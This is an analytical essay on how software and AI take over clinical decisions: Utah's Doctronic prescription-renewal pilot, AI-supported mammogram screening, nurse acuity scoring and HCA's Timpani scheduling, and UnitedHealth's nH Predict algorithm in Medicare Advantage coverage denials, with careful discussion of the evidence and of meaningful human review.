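Human review is supposed to shrink in stages. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors working for Doctronic check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they have gone. From then on, a doctor sees a request only when the software's own rules require it.

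The program gives the company a clinical decision that the patient's usual doctor would previously have made, including whether to renew a prescription and whether to insist on a visit first. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that doctors cannot opt out, because the state lets patients choose whether to use the program. Drug Topics (2026) quotes an account of the pilot in which a Doctronic physician remains the listed prescriber even in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. Holding that physician responsible for the AI's decisions would be a plain case of accountability-authority asymmetry, although the company has accepted liability along with its physicians.

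In April 2026 most members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They objected that nobody had consulted the board and warned that patients who renew without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, saying a doctor was still reviewing every decision.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in the rest. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

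| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 19 | 9 (thought it overcautious) |

The six cases in the top right are the worrying ones. In the first phase, a doctor could ask for a blood test before the patient got the medicine, but in the second the pharmacy would already have the prescription. The State of Utah says that the risk in the disagreements was generally mild and that clinicians reviewing the cases agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The state also removed one drug from the list.

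All the doctors behind the five-month figures worked for Doctronic. Journalists obtained the data for later figures, which Nonalgorithmic summarises. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Reviewers flagged safety concerns about 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state is now checking the company's data with ten volunteer clinicians.

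The AI has probably had little chance to work without prior review, because with 2,317 requests, at most nine groups of medicines could have reached 250 each by September. Much of the evidence therefore concerns software whose work a doctor reviewed, and cannot show how safe the final phase would be.

Handing a case back to a human works only if the software can detect that something is wrong. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, and that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

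Patients may also find it difficult to complain afterwards. The same researchers reported that Doctronic, in its terms, caps damages, requires individual arbitration and denies that the service creates a doctor-patient relationship. But the company carries malpractice insurance, the state agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the state has since listed changes to the terms that clarify liability. Federal law is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, argues that a state waiver does not by itself make unproven medical technology lawful under federal rules.

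Utah has nevertheless widened its testing. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three agreements announced in October. One covers refills and another covers exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. The third lets AI prescribe certain acne medicines, which goes beyond renewing what a doctor chose. Licensed clinicians are to oversee all three in phases.

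### Mammograms and photographs of the eye

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI first scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also gives the radiologists decision support. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the AI score determines whether a second one does.

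The trial's interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for radiologists and no significant rise in false positives.

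Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not by itself show a benefit. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, are a better sign of what screening missed, and they were 12% less common with AI support. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading was not worse. Most of the additional cancers found with AI support were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that early detection could help at least some of these women.

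A software update can change which women reach the cut-off of 10 and so, under a rule like MASAI's, which women's scans go to two readers. A screening service that installs an update without checking its cut-off lets the vendor make that decision. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one commercial model on the same kind of scale. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, so the update would send more women with cancer to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers.

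AI can also be an extra reader instead of replacing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement protects independent human judgement better than MASAI's, but it doesn't save radiologists' time as MASAI's does.

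In autonomous screening for diabetic eye damage, software rather than a specialist reads the image. Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, before a person notices any loss of sight. Clinic staff photograph the retina, and the software returns a referral to an eye specialist, advice to be screened again in a year, or a notice that the image is not good enough. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage. In the trial in primary-care clinics that supported its authorisation, it found most but not all of the patients who needed referral.

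A patient the software refers gets a human opinion, which can correct a false alarm, but a patient it wrongly clears gets none unless she develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. A clinic would therefore need specialists to read a sample of the negative results too.

### When a person reviews the result

The case for delegating decisions to software is strongest where patients would otherwise get care late or not at all. Agweyu and colleagues cite figures of about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. When Utah announced its new pilots in October, an executive at the health system Intermountain said that up to 40% of today's providers are expected to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A person who has run out of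 blood-pressure pills and cannot get an appointment may be safer with an automated renewal than with none, even if a careful doctor would also have ordered blood tests and asked about side effects.

Speed and accuracy can also be reasons to delegate decisions to AI. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported breast screening found more cancers and took less of radiologists' time. If clinicians agree with an AI as often as they agree with one another, requiring a clinician to sign off on every routine case adds delay and may catch few errors. It can also make responsibility less clear, because the clinician who signs appears to have made the decision.

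Critics reply that reviewers who must sign off on a decision catch few errors when they have no real chance to disagree. A doctor with a long queue of renewals has little time for each one, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who approves proposals she could have rejected. The reviewer may also lack information. In Utah's first five months, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could notice that a blood test was missing and ask for it, but they were less likely to notice a new symptom that the chatbot had never asked about. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed.

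A high rate of agreement in such a review is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A better test would have a second clinician examine some of the patients from scratch, without seeing the AI's questions or recommendation, and compare the two decisions.

Utah's AI office has drafted a law that addresses this objection. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text, published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. A meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or confirming only that the system ran would not count. The draft also excludes arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, and reviews by a clinician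 who has too many outputs to check or too little time or information to check them.

By that standard, the second phase of the Doctronic pilot would have no meaningful review, and the first would have it only if the doctors had enough time and information. Systems without meaningful review could still operate, but only under a temporary state agreement with regular audits, which could not waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output, including the developer, could be sued for malpractice as a health-care provider.

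A proper review uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. In MASAI, a radiologist read every woman's mammogram in full, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores. The radiologists could disagree with the AI because they had the mammogram in front of them. A doctor reviewing a renewal in Utah would need something comparable, such as recent blood tests, the notes of the doctor who first prescribed the medicine, and a way to call the patient before the pharmacy fills the order.

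## Software that sets staffing, schedules and workload

Clinicians need time to question what software produces, and on a hospital ward that time depends largely on how many patients each nurse has, a number that software now helps to set. Staffing affects which care patients get, though hospitals tend to treat it as administration. A nurse with four patients may have time to explain a new medicine to one and notice that another has become confused, but with six she may have to leave something out. *Nurse-perceived workload, staffing, and patient turnover* (Ketzer, Musy and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking heavy nursing workloads to missed care, adverse events and higher mortality.

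### From the chart to the number of nurses

Acuity is how much nursing care a patient needs. Many hospitals turn it into a score and use the scores to set staffing, generally in four steps:

1. Charting. Nurses record observations, medicines and treatments.
2. Scoring. A nurse or a program puts each patient into a category or gives the patient a number.
3. Conversion to nursing time. England's most widely used method, the Safer Nursing Care Tool, gives each category a multiplier. This is the number of full-time posts needed to look after one such patient around the clock, allowing for leave and sickness.
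4. Staffing. Managers add up the time and divide it by what one nurse can provide, which gives the number of nurses and so the number of patients each will have.

In many US hospitals, software does the scoring. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, describes products from the health-record vendors Epic and Oracle. Every four to five hours, the products analyse what nurses have charted and predict the staffing needed for the next shift.

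Suppose a ward has 20 patients and its nurses work 12-hour shifts. The hospital allows two hours of nursing per shift for a low-need patient, three for a medium-need patient and six for a high-need patient, and rounds the total up to a whole number of nurses. One high-need patient is having his bladder continuously flushed, but his nurse has been too busy to chart it, so the software scores him as medium-need.

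| | Correct scores | One score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-need patients (2 hours each) | 8 | 8 |
| Medium-need patients (3 hours each) | 9 | 10 |
| High-need patients (6 hours each) | 3 | 2 |
| Nursing hours | 61 | 58 |
| Nurses (hours ÷ 12, rounded up) | 6 | 5 |
| Patients per nurse | 3.3 | 4 |

A three-hour drop in one patient's score has removed 12 hours of nursing. Most drops of that size would make no difference; if ward totals are spread evenly, about one in four would remove a nurse from the ward.

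A manager could defend the smaller team because five nurses provide 60 hours, only one less than the patients actually need, while six would leave 11 hours spare. But the ward uses those spare hours when new patients arrive. Ketzer's team analysed 42,035 shifts worked by 131 nurses in a Swiss hospital and found that each additional patient arriving during a shift was associated with about 29% higher odds that a nurse rated her workload as high. Allysha Shin, an intensive-care nurse at Keck Medicine in California, told Hwang that her unit can easily admit six to eight patients in a shift. When nurses there objected to losing staff, she said, managers replied that they would staff only for the patients present at the time. Deciding how much spare time to pay for is a value judgement, as is setting the threshold for an alert.

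### Who supplies the score

Michael Kennedy, an intensive-care nurse in San Diego and a union member, told Coda's Isobel Cockerell that until 2018, nurses at his hospital filled in a questionnaire about each patient, including how many medicines the patient needed and whether any were intravenous. The answers classed the patient as low, medium or high need, and nurses could point to the result when they asked for more staff. The hospital then bought an Epic program that calculated a score from the chart, so nurses no longer controlled the score. A patient might score 240, but nurses had no cut-offs for judging whether that was high, so they could not use the score to argue for their patients.

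Shin describes a similar change at Keck, where the old system had let nurses add reasons for a higher rating. But the nurses later won a memo leaving the final decision on care hours to a registered nurse.

Automated scores use charted care to estimate how much care patients need. Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse, called Epic's score "more a snapshot of what we've done" than a measure of what the ward needs. Nurses told Hwang that Epic gives little or no credit for comforting families, for teaching patients before the day of discharge, or for the hours of checking before a child receives chemotherapy. When a short-staffed nurse charts late, her patients appear to need less care, so the next shift may be short-staffed too.

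Managers still have good reasons to want a consistent method. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* points out that fixed ratios of patients to nurses ignore how much care needs can vary, even among patients with the same condition on the same ward. When nurses enter the scores themselves, a ward that rates its patients generously may get staff that another ward needs more. *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data* (Meredith, Saville and colleagues, 2025) examined ratings from an English hospital where nurses had put 59% of patients outside the admission units into a single category, in effect stable but dependent. The researchers suspect that nurses overstated some patients' needs to get more staff, although dependent patients also stay longer and so are rated more often. Rating a 30-bed ward three times a day can also take a senior nurse up to half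 an hour.

Meredith's team tested whether a model could replace nurses' ratings, using data such as patients' ages, diagnoses and routes of admission. Its estimates of the staff needed differed from those based on the nurses' ratings by 4.9% on average. On a ward of 20 patients needing about 33 full-time posts, the average error would be about 1.6 posts, and 95% of estimates would be within about 4.2 posts. Keeping one nurse on duty day and night takes more than five posts, so the error would usually be smaller than one nurse per shift.

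The model tended to underestimate staffing where patients needed the most care, and the researchers recommend that managers consider adjusting its higher estimates using professional judgement. The accuracy figures exclude two wards where the estimates were often far off, including a surgical high-care unit where they were too low. The study judged the model against nurses' ratings, so it shows that software can roughly reproduce those ratings, but not that either method provides enough nurses.

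Ketzer's team had less success predicting which shifts nurses would find heavy. Their machine-learning model used staffing, patient numbers, other illnesses and patient turnover, and scored 0.59, little better than chance. The inputs did not include an acuity score, so the result doesn't show how well acuity tools work. The ratings also varied more between nurses than between units, which gives managers some reason not to rely on a single nurse's impression.

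A hospital can use software to make patient assignments more consistent and still leave the decision with a nurse. At the University of California, San Francisco, nurses in the infusion centres, where patients receive drugs by drip, had complained that some got heavier workloads than others. According to TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers*, a tool there now suggests which nurse should take each patient, and the charge nurse can accept or reject it.

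### Timpani

HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit hospital company, uses software called Timpani to schedule its nurses. HCA built it with Palantir, a data-analytics company, and introduced it at nine hospitals in 2023. By November 2026, more than 130 hospitals were using it.

Timpani predicts how many staff each unit will need. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* says Timpani also keeps a "Talent Profile" of each nurse's skills, which it uses to balance new and experienced nurses over a 28-day schedule. It combines this information with staff preferences and scheduling rules and, according to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025), runs millions of scenarios to find the best schedule. MEDITECH's *Dr. Michael Schlosser, MD*, an account of a talk by an HCA executive, lists cost data among the inputs and describes the ideal schedule as a balance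 of costs, patient demand and staff requests. Someone has to decide how much weight each of these gets, and a nurse who sees only her shifts cannot tell how they were weighted.

At HCA Healthcare, a nurse manager reviews each schedule before it takes effect. In 2023, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* that managers' scheduling time had fallen from 10–20 hours a month to one. Schlosser, in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* (2026), puts the time at two to three hours per scheduling cycle. The saving gives managers more time for staff and patients, but the change may also weaken their real authority over the schedule, because managers who no longer build it by hand may not know why each nurse is on each shift.

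The most detailed criticism comes from Wells and Park, whose report for the AI Now Institute appeared on 16 November 2026. They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, reviewed industry and news sources, and ran a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Wells and Park are openly critical of the AI industry and call "AI" a marketing term. They argue that hospitals are adopting these tools haphazardly, with little independent evidence that they work and no clear answer about who is responsible for errors. They also reject the idea of a nursing shortage and blame understaffing on cost-cutting. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the nurses' experiences are.

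Nurses in the study said Timpani had scheduled them for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off, and once left an intensive-care shift badly understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said a team in Nashville controlled the schedules, and staff could reach that team only through the app.

HCA disputes this, saying that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it, that its own clinical and nursing leaders led the design, and that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool. Luke and HCA could both be accurately describing what they see at the same hospital if local managers can change schedules but rarely do, or if staff don't know whom to ask for a change. HCA could clear up much of this by publishing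 how often local managers change schedules after nurses object.

HCA also says that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. There could still be many complaints, because if 100,000 nurses, roughly HCA's total, each made one request a month, there would be 2,000 refusals a month. The figure also doesn't show whether the shifts had enough nurses.

On 2 December 2026, HCA nurses protested in Tampa, Florida, to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Sarasota, told WGCU (*HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm*, 2026) that her department now starts with fewer staff. She said the scheduling software, Timpani, creates partial shifts when they are not needed and leaves gaps at busy times, so patients wait longer for tests, medicines and assessments. In a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, respondents said it made shifts more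 likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths.

The union is starting contract talks at 18 HCA facilities, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), so both sides have a lot at stake. Lower staffing costs alone would not prove the nurses right, because research described in Columbia Business School's *ai driven nurse staffing can cut costs and maintain patient access* found that emergency departments could use predictions to cut costs while maintaining the quality of care. Comparing staffing and patient outcomes before and after Timpani arrived would help show whether it does the same. HCA introduced it in waves, so hospitals still waiting for it could have served as a comparison group.

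### What nurses report in surveys

National Nurses United surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Half said their employer used software to calculate acuity from the record. Of these nurses, 69% (about a third of all respondents) said the result did not match their own assessment. A mismatch could be in either direction, though union leaders say the software scores patients too low.

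Some nurses in the survey also said they could not change what software produced. Where employers used scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or progress towards discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the scores. Where devices captured images or sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the result. Neither figure shows that most nurses are unable to override AI, and each covers only nurses whose employers had that kind of tool. Hwang, writing in the union's own magazine, gives the 29% without mentioning this limit.

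A nurse who cannot change a prediction of complications may still be free to ignore it. But an acuity score goes into the staffing calculation, so the power to change it matters much more. The 40% figure does not cover acuity scores.

The union that sponsored the survey was not neutral. It used the results to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, traces its opposition to such software to the early 2000s. Members worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that many nurses disagree with these scores, but it cannot show how often the nurses were right.

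In a smaller and more recent survey, 38% of nurses said they felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Black Book Research, a market-research company, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. Even if it had chosen them at random, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. Some of the other 62% may be formally allowed to override AI but expect trouble if they do. In the same survey, 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

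### Monitoring nurses' work

Nurses may fear overriding software partly because it tracks them closely. In the Black Book survey, 65% of nurses felt watched by at least one AI system, and 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching.

Seven current and former Kaiser Permanente nurses who give advice by phone described workplace monitoring in CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). They said managers routinely criticised nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes, software tried to predict each day whether they were being unproductive, and Kaiser had used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse wanted to stay on the line with an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, but held back because she feared a lower monthly score and a reprimand. Kaiser denies using average call time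 to assess performance and says its evaluations improve patient outcomes. If the nurse's account is right, the score influenced how much care the patient received, even though nobody ordered the nurse to end the call.

Managers can use similar data to help nurses. HCA has another tool that shows charge nurses which assessments are missing, which medicines are late and who has not had a break. Its chief nursing executive said in TechTarget's *How real-time data empowers ‘healthy’ nursing units at HCA* that a charge nurse who sees a missed medicine can step in and give it. A late medicine might otherwise go unnoticed for hours. But the same entry could count against the nurse who was late when she is reviewed, especially if it does not show that she was helping a colleague. In the Black Book survey, 59% of nurses said that individual measures missed teamwork.

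Monitoring can also distort the records that staffing software depends on. In the survey, 52% of nurses said they had changed the order in which they gave care, or when they charted it, to avoid being flagged. A third said they were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that could have harmed a patient but did not. Hospitals need those reports to tell whether a ward has too few nurses.

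## Insurers' algorithms and the end of paid care

In the United States, doctors have formal authority over treatment, but whoever decides about payment often has the real authority. Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve care before it will pay for it. If the insurer refuses, the doctor's order still stands and the patient may pay for the treatment herself. But Medicare's average payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility was $16,000 in 2023, and few patients can find that much at short notice.

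The best data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of people in these plans need prior authorization for some services. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires it much less often.

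### From a broken hip to a notice

Suppose a woman of 84 with a Medicare Advantage plan breaks her hip. After surgery, her hospital doctor orders rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. The hospital asks the insurer to approve the admission. Under Medicare's rules, the insurer has 72 hours to answer an urgent request and, since January 2026, seven days to answer a standard one. If it refuses, she or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. She may wait in the hospital during this time, and many plans charge patients for each day there.

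If the insurer approves, software compares her with past patients when she reaches the nursing home and predicts a stay of 17 days. The insurer's care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, arranges to review her case shortly before then. By the review, she can walk down a corridor with a frame but cannot climb the stairs to her flat. The coordinator could extend the stay but refers the case to one of the insurer's doctors, who has never met her. He decides that she could have her therapy at home and that coverage will end on day 17.

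The nursing home must give her a written notice at least two days before coverage ends, so it arrives on day 15. She then has up to five levels of appeal:

| Level | Who decides | When she must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fast appeal | An outside quality organisation under contract to Medicare | By noon on the day before coverage ends |
| Reconsideration | The same organisation | Within 60 days |
| Hearing | A federal administrative law judge | Within 60 days, if a minimum sum is at stake |
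| Review | The Medicare Appeals Council | Within 60 days |
| Lawsuit | A federal district court | Within 60 days, if a larger minimum sum is at stake |

Her first deadline to appeal is noon on day 16, less than a day after the notice if it arrives in the afternoon. The outside organisation generally decides by the day coverage ends. If she loses, a reconsideration can take another 14 days, and later levels of appeal take longer. While she waits, she must either leave or stay and risk having to pay. Medicare's rules have been slightly more lenient since 2025. The organisation now accepts late requests, and a patient who goes home keeps her right to appeal.

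The first reviewer is independent and can reverse the decision, an option many people who disagree with an algorithm don't have. But the patient has little time to appeal, and the insurer owes her a detailed explanation only after she has done so. Even if she wins, the insurer can review her again a week later and issue a new notice.

### nH Predict

The best-known tool for predicting these stays is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that the tool uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people among about six million past patients.

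UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the algorithm's outputs: the expected length of stay, the likely gain in function, the expected amount of therapy, the risk of a return to hospital, the help needed after discharge, and where similar patients went next. Some of this is plainly useful, since a coordinator who knows three weeks ahead that a patient will need a bathroom rail can order one.

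The predicted length of stay has the same weakness as the cost score in Obermeyer's study. Some past stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, so a model trained on past stays may predict how long similar patients were covered, which can be shorter than the time they needed.

How closely staff had to follow the prediction is in dispute. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, says internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. A coordinator with 20 such patients would have 340 projected days and a margin of 3.4 days. Giving one patient four extra days to learn to manage stairs would exceed that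 margin unless another patient went home early.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators can approve care, but only doctors, whom it calls medical directors, can deny it. It says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan discharges and to help set the dates of coverage reviews, but they make the final decision on those dates.

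Even if all of this is right, the tool can affect when coverage ends. Suppose each review carries a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a patient's coverage, and that the reviews are independent of one another. The chance of at least one wrong stop over n reviews is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A patient reviewed twice during a long stay has about a 10% chance of having coverage wrongly ended, and one reviewed six times has about a 26% chance. A tool that prompts earlier or more frequent reviews would therefore end more stays, even if no doctor saw its prediction. The coordinator also chooses which cases to refer to a medical director. UnitedHealth has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing continuing stays and 122 medical directors in all. A medical director there is therefore much like the busy superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, deciding cases that somebody else has selected.

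### The case against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone with a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan who lost benefits because of the nH Predict algorithm.

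The families allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement while knowing that it had a 90% error rate. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* quotes their claim that the company counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders to appeal. According to WSFL's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*, the families also allege that the company limited employees' discretion to depart from the tool and threatened them with discipline.

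NaviHealth's spokesman replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the suit has no merit. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that Lokken's records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the main allegations.

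No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. They depend on whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. If the documents had not mentioned physicians, the families might have had much less to sue over.

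The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, gives the families access to much of the evidence of how the tool worked in practice. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on the tool's purpose, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. It must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care after hospital. It does not have to disclose the source code, data or rules. That seems a tolerable loss, since staff targets probably matter more than the code to establishing who decided.

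Magistrate Judge Elkins's May order, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify a class and 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. On 1 September she let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new dates (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September, so the May dates may no longer hold. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

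### How often insurers refuse, and how often they reverse

A US Senate report, which the court cited in its March order, gave the families some support. In October 2024 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of prior authorization requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The rate rose after the insurer adopted naviHealth and nH Predict, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the increase. The figures cover three kinds of facility, and UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for two of them, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals.

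More recent figures come from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), whose *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests to 19 companies in June 2024. These companies insured about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The table combines the inspector general's results, including those summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), with KFF's totals for all services in 2024. The last column is the product of the two before it.

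| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

NaviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing facilities. It refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed. People who already lived in a nursing home fared worst. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for them to have skilled care.

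Comparing insurers' refusal rates can mislead when some require approval more often than others. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received about three requests for each person it insured and UnitedHealth about one. Both therefore refused about 13 requests per 100 people insured.

### What a reversal rate can't show

The 90% "error rate" in the Lokken complaint is the share of appealed denials that ended in a reversal, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. This is not the share of all denials that were wrong. If a is the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that were wrong, and u the share of the unappealed denials that were wrong, then the error rate among all denials is

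a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeals data show the share of refusals that were appealed (a) and the share of appeals that ended in reversal (r), but not the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong (u). For skilled nursing facilities, a is 0.18 and r is 0.95. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the overall error rate for these refusals was 0.17 + 0.82 × u. That is about 25% if a tenth of the unappealed refusals were wrong and 58% if half were, and the possible range is 17% to 99%. The complaint's own figures, 0.2% appealed and 90% reversed, allow any rate from 0.2% to nearly 100%, so they are almost no help in judging the tool's accuracy.

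People who appeal are probably not typical. Some have an unusually strong case or a doctor willing to argue it, which would make u lower than r. Others with equally strong cases may be too ill or confused to appeal, or have no family to do it for them.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that arrived with the appeal. An insurer may also reverse its decision because an appeal it rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's quality rating. If few people appeal, granting those appeals costs the insurer little.

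A better way to estimate the error rate is to have independent clinicians examine a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general's office did this for a 2022 report, using refusals from one week in June 2019, and judged that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in 2019, but people appealed only 7.5% of refusals, so the two figures are compatible. Wrongly refusing 13% of millions of requests would still affect many people, and the rate for nursing-facility refusals in 2024 could well be higher.

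The 97% reversal rate for naviHealth is a reason to distrust the company's first decisions, whether people or software made them. But it is not evidence about nH Predict either, because it covers admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023.

### The case for review

Insurers have a legitimate reason to review care, because doctors and facilities usually earn more by providing more of it, and some of it doesn't help patients. UnitedHealth argues in its memorandum that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs, and that regulators accept such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. A patient who could recover safely at home may also prefer that to another two weeks in an institution.

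Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, according to KFF, and the program met the conditions for going nationwide. Software can also speed up approvals. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could automate half to three-quarters of the manual work of handling requests. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, welcomed the speed but wanted a person to examine a patient's records before any refusal.

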